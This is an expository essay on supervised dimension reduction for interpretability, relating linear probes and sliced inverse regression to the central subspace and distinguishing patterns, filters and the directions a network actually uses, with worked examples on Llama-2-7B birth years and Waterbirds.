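# Supervised dimension reduction on model activations: when it recovers real concept directions and when it invents them

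## What the method does and what it is supposed to find

Supervised dimension reduction on model activations is a way of looking for human concepts inside a trained neural network. A researcher collects inputs, labels each one by some concept (the tense of a sentence, say, or the year a person was born), records the numbers the network computes while processing it, and uses the labels to extract a few directions among those numbers. The researcher then usually claims that these directions represent the concept. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, mostly call this procedure probing. Statisticians have worked on nearly the same problem since around 1990 under the name of sufficient dimension reduction, and they can state exactly what the extracted directions ought to be, which probing researchers often have not done. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater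 (2026) observe in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that assumptions about what it means for a subspace to represent a concept differ between studies and often go unstated.

### A birth year in an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave this model 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and recorded the layer 8 activation on the last token of the name. The concept label is the person's true birth year, between 1900 and 1999. The data form a table with 8,000 rows, 4,096 activation columns and one column of years.

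A linear probe is about the simplest model one can fit to such a table. It predicts the year as w'x + c, where x is the activation, w is a list of 4,096 weights, w'x is the sum of each weight times the matching coordinate of x, and c is a constant. The prediction depends on x only through w'x, so two activations whose difference is perpendicular to w get the same prediction. The probe therefore picks out one direction in activation space, the direction of w.

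Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, give two reasons to expect birth year to lie along a direction in a model's activations. The first is that a model that generalises has to mirror the structure of its subject matter, and years naturally form a line. The second is the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that concepts correspond to linear subspaces of activation space. To test the idea, they recorded activations of Llama 2 13B for 1,000 well-known people and fitted partial least squares, a regression method that looks for directions along which the activations covary most with the label. Seven directions out of 5,120 accounted for 91% of the variance in the birth years that the model gave when asked. The same method fitted to shuffled labels found nothing predictive. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024)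 applies partial least squares with five directions to birth years in two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Heinzerling and Inui generally needed two to six dimensions to predict numeric properties with close to the best accuracy they achieved, even though a number line has only one. So it is safer to look for a subspace, the flat region that several directions span, than for a single "birth-year direction".

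### The central subspace

Write x for the activation, y for the label, and Px for the projection of x onto a subspace S, that is, the part of the activation that lies within S. The subspace is sufficient if

y ⊥ x | Px

where ⊥ stands for independence and the bar for "given". Someone who knows Px learns nothing more about the birth year from the rest of the activation. The whole activation space always passes this test, and so does any subspace that contains a sufficient one, which means that sufficiency alone selects very little. Statisticians therefore take the intersection of all sufficient subspaces. When the intersection is itself sufficient, it is the central subspace, the smallest subspace that loses nothing. According to Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On Consistency and Sparsity for Sliced Inverse Regression in High Dimensions*, mild conditions guarantee this. It can still fail. If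 two coordinates of the activation always hold the same number, and the year depends on that number, either coordinate is enough by itself, yet the two lines have only the origin in common.

The definition covers the whole distribution of the label, not just its average, so the central subspace would also include a direction that predicts only how widely birth years vary. The definition involves only x and y, so it doesn't take into account the layers that come after the activation.

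A subspace can be sufficient even when the rest of the activation also helps predict the label. Suppose that the year depends only on the first coordinate, and that the second coordinate correlates with the first. The first coordinate then spans the central subspace, but a probe on the second would still predict the year fairly well. Naowarat and colleagues use the term "leakage" for the accuracy that a probe reaches outside a chosen subspace. They found a lot of leakage for gender in BERT, an older language model. The subspace that logistic regression picked out allowed the best possible prediction, and what remained after removing it allowed nearly as good a prediction. This is good evidence that the activations are redundant, but it does not by itself show that the chosen subspace was insufficient, because the leftover coordinates may only repeat what the subspace already contains.

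Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, put the same idea as a model:

y = f(b1'x, ..., bd'x, ε)

Here b1 to bd are unknown directions, ε is noise independent of x, and Li assumes nothing about the function f. Hopefully, d is small compared with the number of coordinates. Equivalently, y depends on x only through the d numbers b1'x to bd'x, so the b's span a sufficient subspace.

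No amount of data can identify the b's themselves. If d = 2, we can define c1 = b1 + b2 and c2 = b1 − b2. Then b1'x = (c1'x + c2'x)/2 and b2'x = (c1'x − c2'x)/2, so we can rewrite f as another function g of c1'x and c2'x that produces the same labels from the same activations. Since f is unknown, there is no reason to prefer the b's to the c's. The two pairs have the same span, and the data can determine only that span. Even when d = 1, the data don't determine the length or sign of b1. A researcher who extracts a plane for birth year and calls one of its axes "century" and the other "decade" has chosen those axes for reasons that don't come from the model.

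### Where the idea comes from

The term "sufficient" comes from R. A. Fisher, who in 1922 described the aim of statistics as the reduction of data and called a summary sufficient if it keeps all the relevant information about the quantity under study. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, traces the philosophy of dimension reduction in regression to this idea. Cook also notes that Fisher faced the practical problem two years later, in a study of rainfall and wheat yields at Rothamsted, where the plausible weather variables could easily outnumber the years of crop records.

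The older tool for such problems is principal component analysis, whose history goes back at least to 1878. It keeps the directions along which the predictors vary most and does not use the response. David Cox objected in 1968 that there is no logical reason why a response should not depend on the least important component. The same objection applies to activations, because the directions along which they vary most may be unrelated to birth years.

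Li's method uses the response. Li presented it in talks from 1985 on and published it in June 1991, with a simulation that reduced ten predictors to two using 400 observations. Cook and Weisberg, in their *Comment* on the article, expected the approach to become a useful paradigm, and it did. Cook worked out the central subspace over the following years. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence*, list many successors, including sliced average variance estimation (also 1991), principal Hessian directions (1992) and directional regression (2007), and add four new estimators. The target has hardly changed since 1991, but Li's simulation had 40 observations per predictor, while the Llama data have about two.

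### Sliced inverse regression in five steps

Predicting a year from 4,096 coordinates is a hard regression problem. Li's method reverses the problem and regresses each coordinate on the year, which gives 4,096 easy regressions with one explanatory variable each. As the year runs from 1900 to 1999, the average activation traces a curve through activation space called the inverse regression curve. Sliced inverse regression (SIR) roughly estimates this curve and finds the directions in which it extends.

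1. **Whiten.** Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, and replace each x by z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). Every direction now has variance one, and no two coordinates correlate.
2. **Slice.** Sort the inputs by label and cut them into H groups of about equal size. For the birth years, ten slices would hold 800 names each.
3. **Average.** Compute the mean of z within each slice. These H points are the estimate of the curve.
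4. **Take eigenvectors.** Form the covariance matrix of the slice means, weighting each slice by its share of the inputs, and keep the d eigenvectors u with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the variance along u that falls between slices.
5. **Map back.** Multiply each u by Σ^(−1/2). The resulting vectors b estimate a basis of the central subspace in the original coordinates.

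If the slice means for successive decades lie along a straight line, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest and SIR returns one direction. If they follow a curve, a second eigenvalue also rises. Since the weighted slice means sum to zero, H slices can yield at most H − 1 directions.

This works because the label adds nothing about the rest of x once b1'x to bd'x are known. The average activation for people born in 1950 is therefore the average of their expected activations given b1'x to bd'x. Under the linearity condition, a requirement on the shape of the cloud of activations, each of these expected activations differs from μ by a linear combination of Σb1 to Σbd. The average for 1950 does too, so multiplying its difference from μ by the inverse of Σ gives a vector in the span of b1 to bd. Steps 1 and 5 together perform this multiplication.

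The averages therefore move along Σb, while the prediction uses the direction b, so a concept's pattern and its filter generally point in different directions. The theorem also places the curve inside the central subspace but does not guarantee that the curve spans it. Lin and colleagues list spanning as a separate requirement, called the coverage condition.

### Ordinary probes as a special case

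Many concept labels are categories. For example, a sentence is either in the past tense or not, and each biography that Naowarat and colleagues used is labeled with one of 28 professions. Step 2 is then unnecessary because the classes already are the slices, as *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) points out. Without that step, the method is linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification technique that originated in Fisher's 1936 work.

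Discriminant analysis looks for directions that separate the class means widely compared with the spread inside the classes. Let B be the covariance of the class means and W the average covariance within a class. The method solves

Be = λWe

for directions e with large λ. The total covariance is Σ = W + B, so one can replace W by Σ − B and rearrange:

Be = [λ/(1 + λ)] Σe

This is the equation that SIR solves in steps 4 and 5, with eigenvalue α = λ/(1 + λ). Because α rises whenever λ does, the two methods return the same directions in the same order. Prendergast and Smith (2019) set out this correspondence in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, credit it to Li, and show that the two methods' directions differ only in length.

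With two classes, the method finds a single direction, the inverse of Σ times the difference of means. A least-squares probe trained on labels 0 and 1 finds the same direction. Logistic regression, the usual probe for categories, optimises a different objective but has the same target when the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The plain difference of means differs from all three because it is not multiplied by the inverse of Σ.

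The birth-year probe also belongs here, although its label is a number. Its weights estimate Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between activation and year. That covariance is a weighted sum of points on the centred inverse regression curve, so under the linearity condition the least-squares direction also lies in the central subspace. Training a linear probe therefore estimates part of a central subspace, and the guarantees and failures of such estimates apply to it.

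SIR has a strong guarantee when the activations in each class are normal with one common covariance. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) explains that SIR is then the maximum likelihood estimator of the central subspace, which makes it optimal in large samples in the way such estimators are. The same paper is less favourable to SIR for a continuous label, because slicing discards information within each slice, so that people born in 1921 and 1929 are treated as the same if they fall in the same slice.

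### From prediction to use

All of this concerns what one can predict from an activation. To find out whether the network uses the directions, one has to change the activation and watch the output. Heinzerling and Inui pushed activations along the directions they had found. Llama 2 13B correctly answers 1902 when asked for Karl Popper's year of birth. As they pushed further along the fifth direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing along the first direction, which covaries most with birth year, changed the answer less regularly.

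An interchange intervention is a more careful version, because it takes the size of the push from a second, real input. Choose a base prompt about someone born in the 1920s, a source prompt about someone born in the 1980s, and a direction v of length one. The new activation for the base prompt is

x_base + (v'x_source − v'x_base) v

Suppose the base activation has the value 2 along v and the source activation has the value 7. The researcher runs the network on the base prompt, adds 5v at the chosen layer, which leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged, and lets the remaining layers run. Without this change, the model should complete "was born in 19" with the digit 2. If the later layers take the birth year from v, the prediction should shift towards 8. If the prediction doesn't shift across many pairs of prompts, v lies outside the used subspace (the set of directions whose change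 alters what the rest of the network computes), even if v predicts the year well.

Emneby and colleagues ran this test on their birth-year probe. The unregularised least-squares probe explained about 93% of the variance in birth years on the names used to fit it. Interchanges along its direction moved the output so little that the error against the source's decade was 13.7 squared decades, the same as with no intervention. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimising the effect of the interchanges rather than the accuracy of a prediction. Interchanges along the DAS direction cut the error to 6.4. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the probe's, at an angle of 84.7 degrees.

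A gap like that can arise in two ways. First, the estimate may not match the central subspace. There is reason to suspect this for the probe here, because a version fitted to 80% of the names left about 5% of the variance unexplained on those names but 38% on the rest, so much of what the probe had found was peculiar to its sample. Second, the central subspace may not match what the network uses. More data cannot show whether it does, because the definition of the central subspace does not take the later layers into account.

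Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, proved that the two agree in one special case. When a network is trained to predict a response from its inputs and its first layer is restricted to d directions, those directions span the central mean subspace in the best such network. The central mean subspace is the counterpart of the central subspace for the average response. The later layers of such a network receive only those d directions, and the network is trained to predict the response itself. Llama-2-7B was instead trained to predict the next token of any text, which does not require its later layers to get a birth year from the directions that best predict it.

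## Deciding which direction counts as the real one

Even with perfect estimates, the birth-year probe and distributed alignment search could have found different directions in Llama-2-7B, because "the direction of a concept" can mean at least three things. The pattern is the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes. The filter is the direction that best predicts the concept. The used subspace is the part of activation space that later layers respond to. Activations and labels determine the pattern and the filter, but not the used subspace. A short formula converts the pattern into the filter and vice versa.

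### Patterns and filters

The distinction between pattern and filter comes from brain imaging. Researchers often train a classifier on many sensors to distinguish two mental states, then take a large weight on a sensor as a sign that it measures activity related to the task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why this can be wrong. Suppose sensor A records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, while sensor B records only the heartbeat. Then A − B recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier uses the weights 1 and −1. B gets as large a weight as A, although it records none of the signal. In another of the paper's examples, two classes differ on average in only one channel, but the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the other channel, which raises the correlation with the label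 from 0.83 to 0.92.

A forward model describes how a hidden source produces the measurements, and its coefficients form the pattern. A backward model recovers the source from the measurements, and its coefficients form the filter. According to Haufe and colleagues, the right choice depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because it shows where the signal is. The filter is better for someone building a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient, who mainly needs accurate decoding.

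Research on artificial networks now makes the same distinction under other names. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) distinguish two directions in vision networks: an encoding direction, used to write a concept into the activation, and a decoding direction, used to read it out. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) distinguishes a decoding probe, which predicts the label from the activation, from an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from the label.

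To see how the two directions relate, write the centred activation as

x = aT + n

where T is the label with its mean subtracted, a is the pattern, and n is everything else that makes activations vary. Assume that n does not correlate with T. A least-squares probe chooses w to minimise the average of (T − w'x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = cov(x, T), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The right-hand side equals var(T)a, so

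w = var(T) Σ⁻¹a

The filter is therefore proportional to the inverse covariance times the pattern, so multiplying the filter by the covariance Σ recovers the pattern up to scale. For a single direction, this is the theorem Haufe and colleagues use to turn classifier weights back into patterns.

If n correlates with T, the difference of means no longer isolates the concept. For example, if past-tense sentences tend to be longer in the chosen inputs, the difference of means also includes any effect of length on the activations. The filter depends even on variation unrelated to the label, because Σ includes all of it. Adding inputs that vary in topic can rotate the filter for tense without changing the pattern.

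The pattern and the filter are parallel exactly when the pattern is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning it lies along a principal axis of the activations. If the covariance is isotropic, so that activations vary equally in every direction, this holds for every concept. Uncorrelated coordinates don't guarantee this. If their variances are 1 and 4, for example, a pattern of (1, 1) gives a filter proportional to (1, 0.25).

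Sliced inverse regression whitens the data, which makes the covariance isotropic, so the filter and the pattern coincide until the final step. With two classes, the whitened eigenvector u is proportional to Σ^(−1/2)a. The method then multiplies u by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the filter. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) instead would give the pattern.

### Which one is the central subspace?

Sufficient dimension reduction aims at the filter. Suppose that T is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the activations in the two classes are normal with means a and −a, and that both classes have covariance W. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at x is then

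2a'W⁻¹x

By Bayes' rule, the probability that T = +1 depends on x only through this number, so the line through W⁻¹a is sufficient. Because the label does depend on the activation, no smaller subspace is sufficient, and this line is the central subspace.

The least-squares filter also lies on this line, since linear discriminant analysis, which uses W, and the least-squares probe, which uses Σ, find the same direction for two classes. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* proves a more general version for labels with any number of values. When activations are normal with the same covariance W at each label value, the central subspace is W⁻¹ times the span of the differences between the means. If the variation within each class is isotropic, W⁻¹ only rescales, so the central subspace is the span of the mean differences.

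A theorem that an estimator recovers the central subspace is thus about filters, and does not support the claim that the network writes the concept along the extracted direction.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Let an activation have two coordinates:

z1 = T + u

z2 = u + e

The label T is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The terms u and e are normal noise with variances 1 and 0.25, independent of each other and of T. This is the heartbeat example with noise added. Both coordinates contain the interference u, but only z1 contains the concept.

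If T changes from −1 to +1 while u and e stay fixed, the activation moves by (2, 0), so the pattern is (1, 0). The covariance within each class has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.25), and its inverse has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 4). Multiplying the inverse by the pattern gives the filter, (5, −4), which is 38.7 degrees from the pattern.

The weight of −4 may look strange for a coordinate that is independent of the label. Its purpose becomes clear when we write out the score:

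5z1 − 4z2 = 5T + u − 4e

The filter's weight of −4 on z2 cancels most of the interference. A weight of −5 would cancel all of it, but would add more of e, raising the noise variance from 5 to 6.25. With a weight of −4, the class means lie √5, or about 2.24, standard deviations from the boundary between the classes, and the filter classifies 98.7% of inputs correctly. Using the pattern as a detector means using z1 alone, which reduces the distance to one standard deviation and the accuracy to 84.1%.

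Removal works the other way round. Projecting out the filter leaves only the component along (4, 5), whose score is

4z1 + 5z2 = 4T + 9u + 5e

Projecting out the best detector still leaves enough information to classify 66.6% of inputs correctly. Projecting out the pattern leaves z2, which can't be used to classify inputs better than chance. The best detector is a poor choice for deletion here because it only partly aligns with the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

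Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in an appendix on patterns and filters in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Subtracting a multiple of a single direction can remove everything a linear probe could find only if that direction is the pattern. The erasure method LEACE subtracts along the pattern and uses the filter to decide how much. The rule is one possible reason Naowarat and colleagues found that gender leaked in BERT, since removing a filter generally leaves some linear information behind, even if the network stores the concept along only one direction.

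### Why activations and labels cannot establish use

Even if a researcher estimated both the pattern and the filter without error, the estimates would not show what the network does with the concept.

1. A linear probe, a difference of means or sliced inverse regression takes a table of activations and a column of concept labels as its only input.
2. Two networks can have identical layers up to the one under study and different layers after it.
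3. These networks compute the same activation for every input. The labels come from the experimenter, so both networks yield the same table and the same labels.
4. From identical data, the method extracts identical directions.
5. The two networks can have different used subspaces.
6. The extracted directions therefore match the used subspace of at most one of them, and nothing in the data indicates which.

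Only the claim that the used subspaces can differ needs an example. Suppose the later layers depend only on one number, r'z, computed from the two coordinates above. Changes at right angles to r then have no effect, so the used subspace is the line through r. Here are three possible sets of later layers, all consistent with exactly the same activations and labels.

| What the later layers read | Change when T goes from −1 to +1 | Change when a researcher adds (5, −4) |
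|---|---|---|
| z1 | 2 | 5 |
| z2 | 0 | −4 |
| 4z1 + 5z2 | 8 | 0 |

The network that reads z2 doesn't use the concept, even though a probe detects it with 98.7% accuracy. Pushing along the filter would still change this network's output, because the filter has a component along z2. The output of the network that reads 4z1 + 5z2 depends strongly on the concept, but the same push leaves that output unchanged. Intervening along a filter can therefore give both false positives and false negatives about whether a network uses a concept. Pushing along the pattern, (1, 0), would give the right answer in all three cases.

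Doumanoglou and colleagues perturb activations along the encoding direction, which they describe as answering the causal question of how a prediction responds to a concept. I would emphasize that the answer comes from the perturbation, since computing the direction without running the later layers doesn't show how the prediction responds.

A nonlinear probe with unlimited data would also return the same result for all three networks, so the argument does not depend on linearity or sample size. The argument does not apply to distributed alignment search, because that method runs the later layers.

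Some labels come from the model's own behaviour. Heinzerling and Inui, for example, labelled people by the birth year the model gave when asked. Changing the later layers changes these labels, so the two networks no longer yield the same data. This difference can be enough to identify the used subspace. If the answer depends only on r'x, and the activations vary freely in every direction, then the central subspace for the answer is the line through r, which is the used subspace.

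Such cases are rare in language models. A model's answer can also depend on activations at other token positions, and some directions may hardly vary. If two coordinates always hold the same number, later layers give the same answers whichever one they read, so the data are again identical even though the computations differ.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which the label is whether a model refuses a request. Even if a layer's activations predict refusal accurately, an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations might not change the behaviour. Accurate prediction therefore supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. Joshi and colleagues compare this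 to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

There is evidence that information can be decodable without being used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from brains and networks. Neuroscientists can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. In language models, a probe's accuracy on a linguistic property does not reliably indicate how much that property matters for the model's behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's training task did not require.

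### What training makes likely

One objection is that the argument allows any later layers, whereas training produces particular ones. The training signal reaches the studied layer mainly through later layers, so it changes the activations in ways that reduce the loss given how those layers use them. If a concept is prominent in a trained network's activations, it is probably because later layers use it. The network that doesn't use z1 would then be logically possible but rare.

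I think this reply is right about a lot. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) found that the alignment between a network's representations and its task emerges during training. Random networks had poor alignment even when they were large enough to permit accurate predictions. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) go further and propose that activations, weights and gradients become aligned with each other in most hidden layers. If that held everywhere, the directions in which activations vary would also be the ones that the next layer's weights use and that affect the loss. But they also describe how the alignment breaks down, and in their theory it depends on a balance between gradient noise and regularisation.

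In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue from architecture rather than training. Parts of a transformer, the standard design for language models, pass information on through linear maps. Their theorem states that any feature recoverable through such a map has a subspace that stays the same across contexts. This helps explain why linear probes succeed, but the reply also depends on the converse, that the network acts on any feature with such a subspace, which the theorem does not establish.

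Their experiment also shows that a network can use information a linear probe misses. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe also succeeded in some runs where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.

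Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tested the reply most directly in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They examined the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 points during training, for 12 concepts such as part of speech and type of named entity. At each layer, they trained a probe and measured how much of the gradient of the next-token loss falls inside the subspace spanned by the probe's weights, compared with a random subspace of the same dimension. They then subtracted the same quantity for a control probe trained on labels assigned at random to each word. A positive result means that the loss is more sensitive to the probe's directions than expected from a probe that merely memorises words.

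In Pythia-1B, the alignment was positive in 59% of measurements from the first 32 training steps and in 90% of those from step 64 onwards. Its first clear peak usually came at or before the steepest rise in the probe's performance, as we should expect if the loss shapes the concepts that probes later find. For several concepts, including part of speech, the alignment then fell but stayed positive, while decodability stayed high. For one measure of how strongly three successive tokens go together, the alignment stayed close to zero throughout. A concept's decodability at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the loss still is to its directions.

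Even a positive measurement does not show that the network responds to the concept. If the two-coordinate example gains 998 coordinates that carry only independent noise, and the later layers read z2 alone, the filter is still (5, −4), with zeros elsewhere. It captures 16/41, or 39%, of the squared gradient, while a random direction would capture 0.1% on average. The loss is then very sensitive to the filter's direction, although the network does not respond to the concept. The control probe corrects for memorised words but may not correct for this problem.

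Other results limit the reply more strongly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that the features that cause a probe's score inside Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B hardly overlap with those that drive the text the model generates. But probes do sometimes find a direction that changes the model's behaviour, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from one.

The philosophical analysis *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that later layers could use. If a probe no more powerful than those layers can decode the information, this supports the claim that the layers could use it. It doesn't show that they do, since an input's properties can stay in the activation simply because no layer removes them.

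Training therefore gives us some reason to expect that a network uses a concept that is easy to decode, but much less reason to expect that it uses the extracted direction. In Llama-2-7B, for example, birth-year interchanges along the direction from distributed alignment search shifted the model's answers, but interchanges along the probe's direction did not.

### From the filter to the pattern on Waterbirds

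If a researcher has only activations and labels, is the pattern or the filter the better guess at what a trained readout relies on? Fel and colleagues compare them with continuum regression, a family of methods that Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. For a direction v of length one, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between v'x and the label, and let V(v) be the variance of v'x. Continuum regression picks the v that maximises

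R²(v) V(v)^γ

γ sets how much weight variance gets. At γ = 0 only prediction matters, and the result is the filter. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches the first principal component. At γ = 1 the result is the difference of means. For balanced labels of +1 and −1, R²(v) = (v'a)²/V(v), so the product is (v'a)², which is largest when v points along a.

The two-coordinate example gives these values:

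| γ | Direction | R² | Variance | Accuracy | Accuracy after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −4) | 0.83 | 0.73 | 98.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| ∞ | (1, 0.69) | 0.25 | 2.69 | 71.9% | 88.1% |

Their experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, the type of bird always matched the background, so a classifier could fit the labels using either one. Fel and colleagues trained new classifiers on 384-coordinate activations from DINOv2, a vision network they kept frozen. For each of a range of values of γ, they estimated a background direction v and penalised the classifier for relying on it. In the test images, each type of bird appeared on both backgrounds, and they scored the classifier by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. A classifier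 that relied only on the background would get almost all the mismatched birds wrong.

Directions at the filter end did worst, with a worst-group accuracy of about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. A logistic probe did somewhat better. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed level between about 1 and 2, where the difference of means lies, and fell again as the direction turned towards the principal component. Near γ = 1.5, only the nonlinear classifier improved further, by 1.5 points.

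For a linear classifier, the algebra explains why the filter does badly. A penalty along the filter pushes the classifier's weights to be perpendicular to it, but the reading 4z1 + 5z2 is perpendicular to the filter and still depends on the concept. A penalty along the pattern prevents that dependence. The experiment shows that the pattern's advantage carries over to a nonlinear classifier and real activations, and that the exact value of γ matters little. It tested newly trained classifiers, so it doesn't show which directions DINOv2's own later layers use.

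The size of the filter's disadvantage is also uncertain. The directions were estimated from 512 validation images, which is very few for inverting a covariance matrix with 384 rows. With so few images, least squares would explain about three quarters of the variance in random labels. Some of the poor result at γ = 0 may therefore be due to a badly estimated filter, and the logistic probe's better result is compatible with this. A comparison with many more images would show how much of the disadvantage comes from estimation error and how much from the filter itself.

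## Checking that the labels and inputs can single out one direction

More images would give a better estimate of the Waterbirds filter, but some quantities can't be determined however many inputs a researcher collects. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, meaning that two different values could never produce the same distribution of activations and labels. The length, sign and axes already mentioned are not identifiable, and sometimes the subspace itself isn't either. An estimator will still return a subspace, but the result depends on the algorithm's internal choices rather than on the network.

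### When a central subspace exists

*On Foundations of Regression Graphics* (Chiaromonte and Cook, 1997) reviews the theory of dimension reduction at the population level, meaning for a known distribution instead of a sample. The central subspace is the intersection of all sufficient subspaces, so there can be at most one, but it may not exist because that intersection may not itself be sufficient. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) notes that some sufficient subspace always exists even when the central subspace does not, then assumes, like most work in the field, that the central subspace exists.

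The standard condition, which Cook gave in 1998, is that the activations have a density and that its support (the region where activations can occur) is convex. Convex means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A normal distribution meets the condition because its density is positive everywhere.

To see why the shape matters, suppose each coordinate of a two-coordinate activation is sufficient by itself. Changing one coordinate then can't change the distribution of the label, because the other stays fixed. In a convex region, small steps along the coordinates connect any two interior points, so the label has the same distribution everywhere and no direction is needed. If the region has a gap, these steps may not connect the two sides, and the label's distribution could differ between them.

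Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, state a weaker condition, that the activations have a density and the boundary of its support has zero volume. This is too weak. In one counterexample, the activations fill two discs of radius 1, centred at (0, 0) and (5, 5), and the label marks which disc an activation is in. The boundary is two circles, which have no area, so the condition holds. Either coordinate alone determines the label, but the two axes meet only at the origin, so there is no central subspace. The proof shows that, within any small ball inside the support, the average label depends only on the projection onto the intersection of the two subspaces. It does not rule out a different dependence in another ball, and here the label is 0 throughout one disc and 1 throughout the other.

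Categorical concepts can easily produce this situation, since the activations of two classes may form separate clusters. Many directions then separate the classes perfectly, and sufficiency does not distinguish between them. Replacing the discs with normal clouds of standard deviation 0.5 makes the line through (1, 1) the unique central subspace. But the first coordinate alone would misclassify only about three inputs in ten million. The uniqueness comes from the assumed shape of the tails, where a researcher has almost no data.

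Strictly speaking, the definition has a more basic problem when applied to neural networks. A language model computes one fixed activation for each prompt, and the possible prompts form a countable list. For almost every direction v, v'x takes a different value for each distinct activation, because the exceptions form a countable collection of hyperplanes, which has zero volume. The exact value of v'x therefore identifies the whole activation. Almost every direction is sufficient by itself, so there is no central subspace unless the label is independent of the activation.

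The usual solution is to treat the activations as draws from a smooth density, or to add a little normal noise to them before the analysis. The noise makes the density positive everywhere, so Cook's condition holds, and it makes the lookup impossible. This is a sensible idealisation, since no realistic probe would work by lookup. But the central subspace is then a property of the smoothed distribution, and the amount of smoothing can matter when the clusters are far apart.

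### Redundant coordinates

Cook's condition also fails when the activations lie in a lower-dimensional set, as in the earlier example of two coordinates that always hold the same number. *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks* (2021) gives the general argument. Suppose that u'x equals a constant k for every activation. Then

b'x = (b + u)'x − k

so any function of b'x is also a function of (b + u)'x. The data cannot distinguish b from b + u, or from b + 10u.

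Park, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data*, prove the more drastic result that when predictors sum to a constant, as the proportions of different bacteria in a sample do, no central subspace exists for any label that depends on them. Each proportion equals one minus the sum of the others, so dropping any single coordinate loses no information. The subspace that ignores the first coordinate is therefore sufficient, as is the subspace that ignores the second, and so on. A central subspace would have to lie in all of these, but they share only the zero vector, which is not sufficient for a label that depends on the predictors.

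Their data come from microbiology, but many transformers impose a similar constraint. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates, so they sum to zero. The learned rescaling that follows changes this constraint but doesn't remove it. A researcher who records activations right after this step can restore uniqueness by removing u, the direction along which they never vary. This chooses the b with no component along u, but that choice is a convention, and the later layers might use b + u instead.

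When the predictors almost satisfy a linear constraint, the direction is identifiable in principle but can still be estimated badly. *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks* tests this with ten predictors, the first of which equals minus half the sum of the second and third, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The response depends only on the fourth predictor. Over 100 samples of 100 observations each, the established estimator MAVE (minimum average variance estimation) had a mean error of 0.917 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The mean error was 0.164 for an estimator based on conditional variance and 0.101 for one based on a neural network. The correct direction is nonzero only in its fourth entry, but a typical MAVE estimate began (0.815, 0.404, 0.402, −0.102). This is close to the direction along which the predictors hardly vary,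 which begins (0.816, 0.408, 0.408, 0).

The same thing happened with 21,613 house sales, where living area equals the area above ground plus the basement area. MAVE gave these three variables the weights 0.577, −0.577 and −0.577, a combination that is always zero. MAVE explained less than 2% of the variance in prices on held-out houses, compared with 47% for the neural network and 70% for the conditional variance estimator. When the researchers dropped the basement variable, MAVE found a completely different direction, in which latitude had the largest weight. Nearly constant directions can also cause problems for SIR, because it inverts the covariance matrix.

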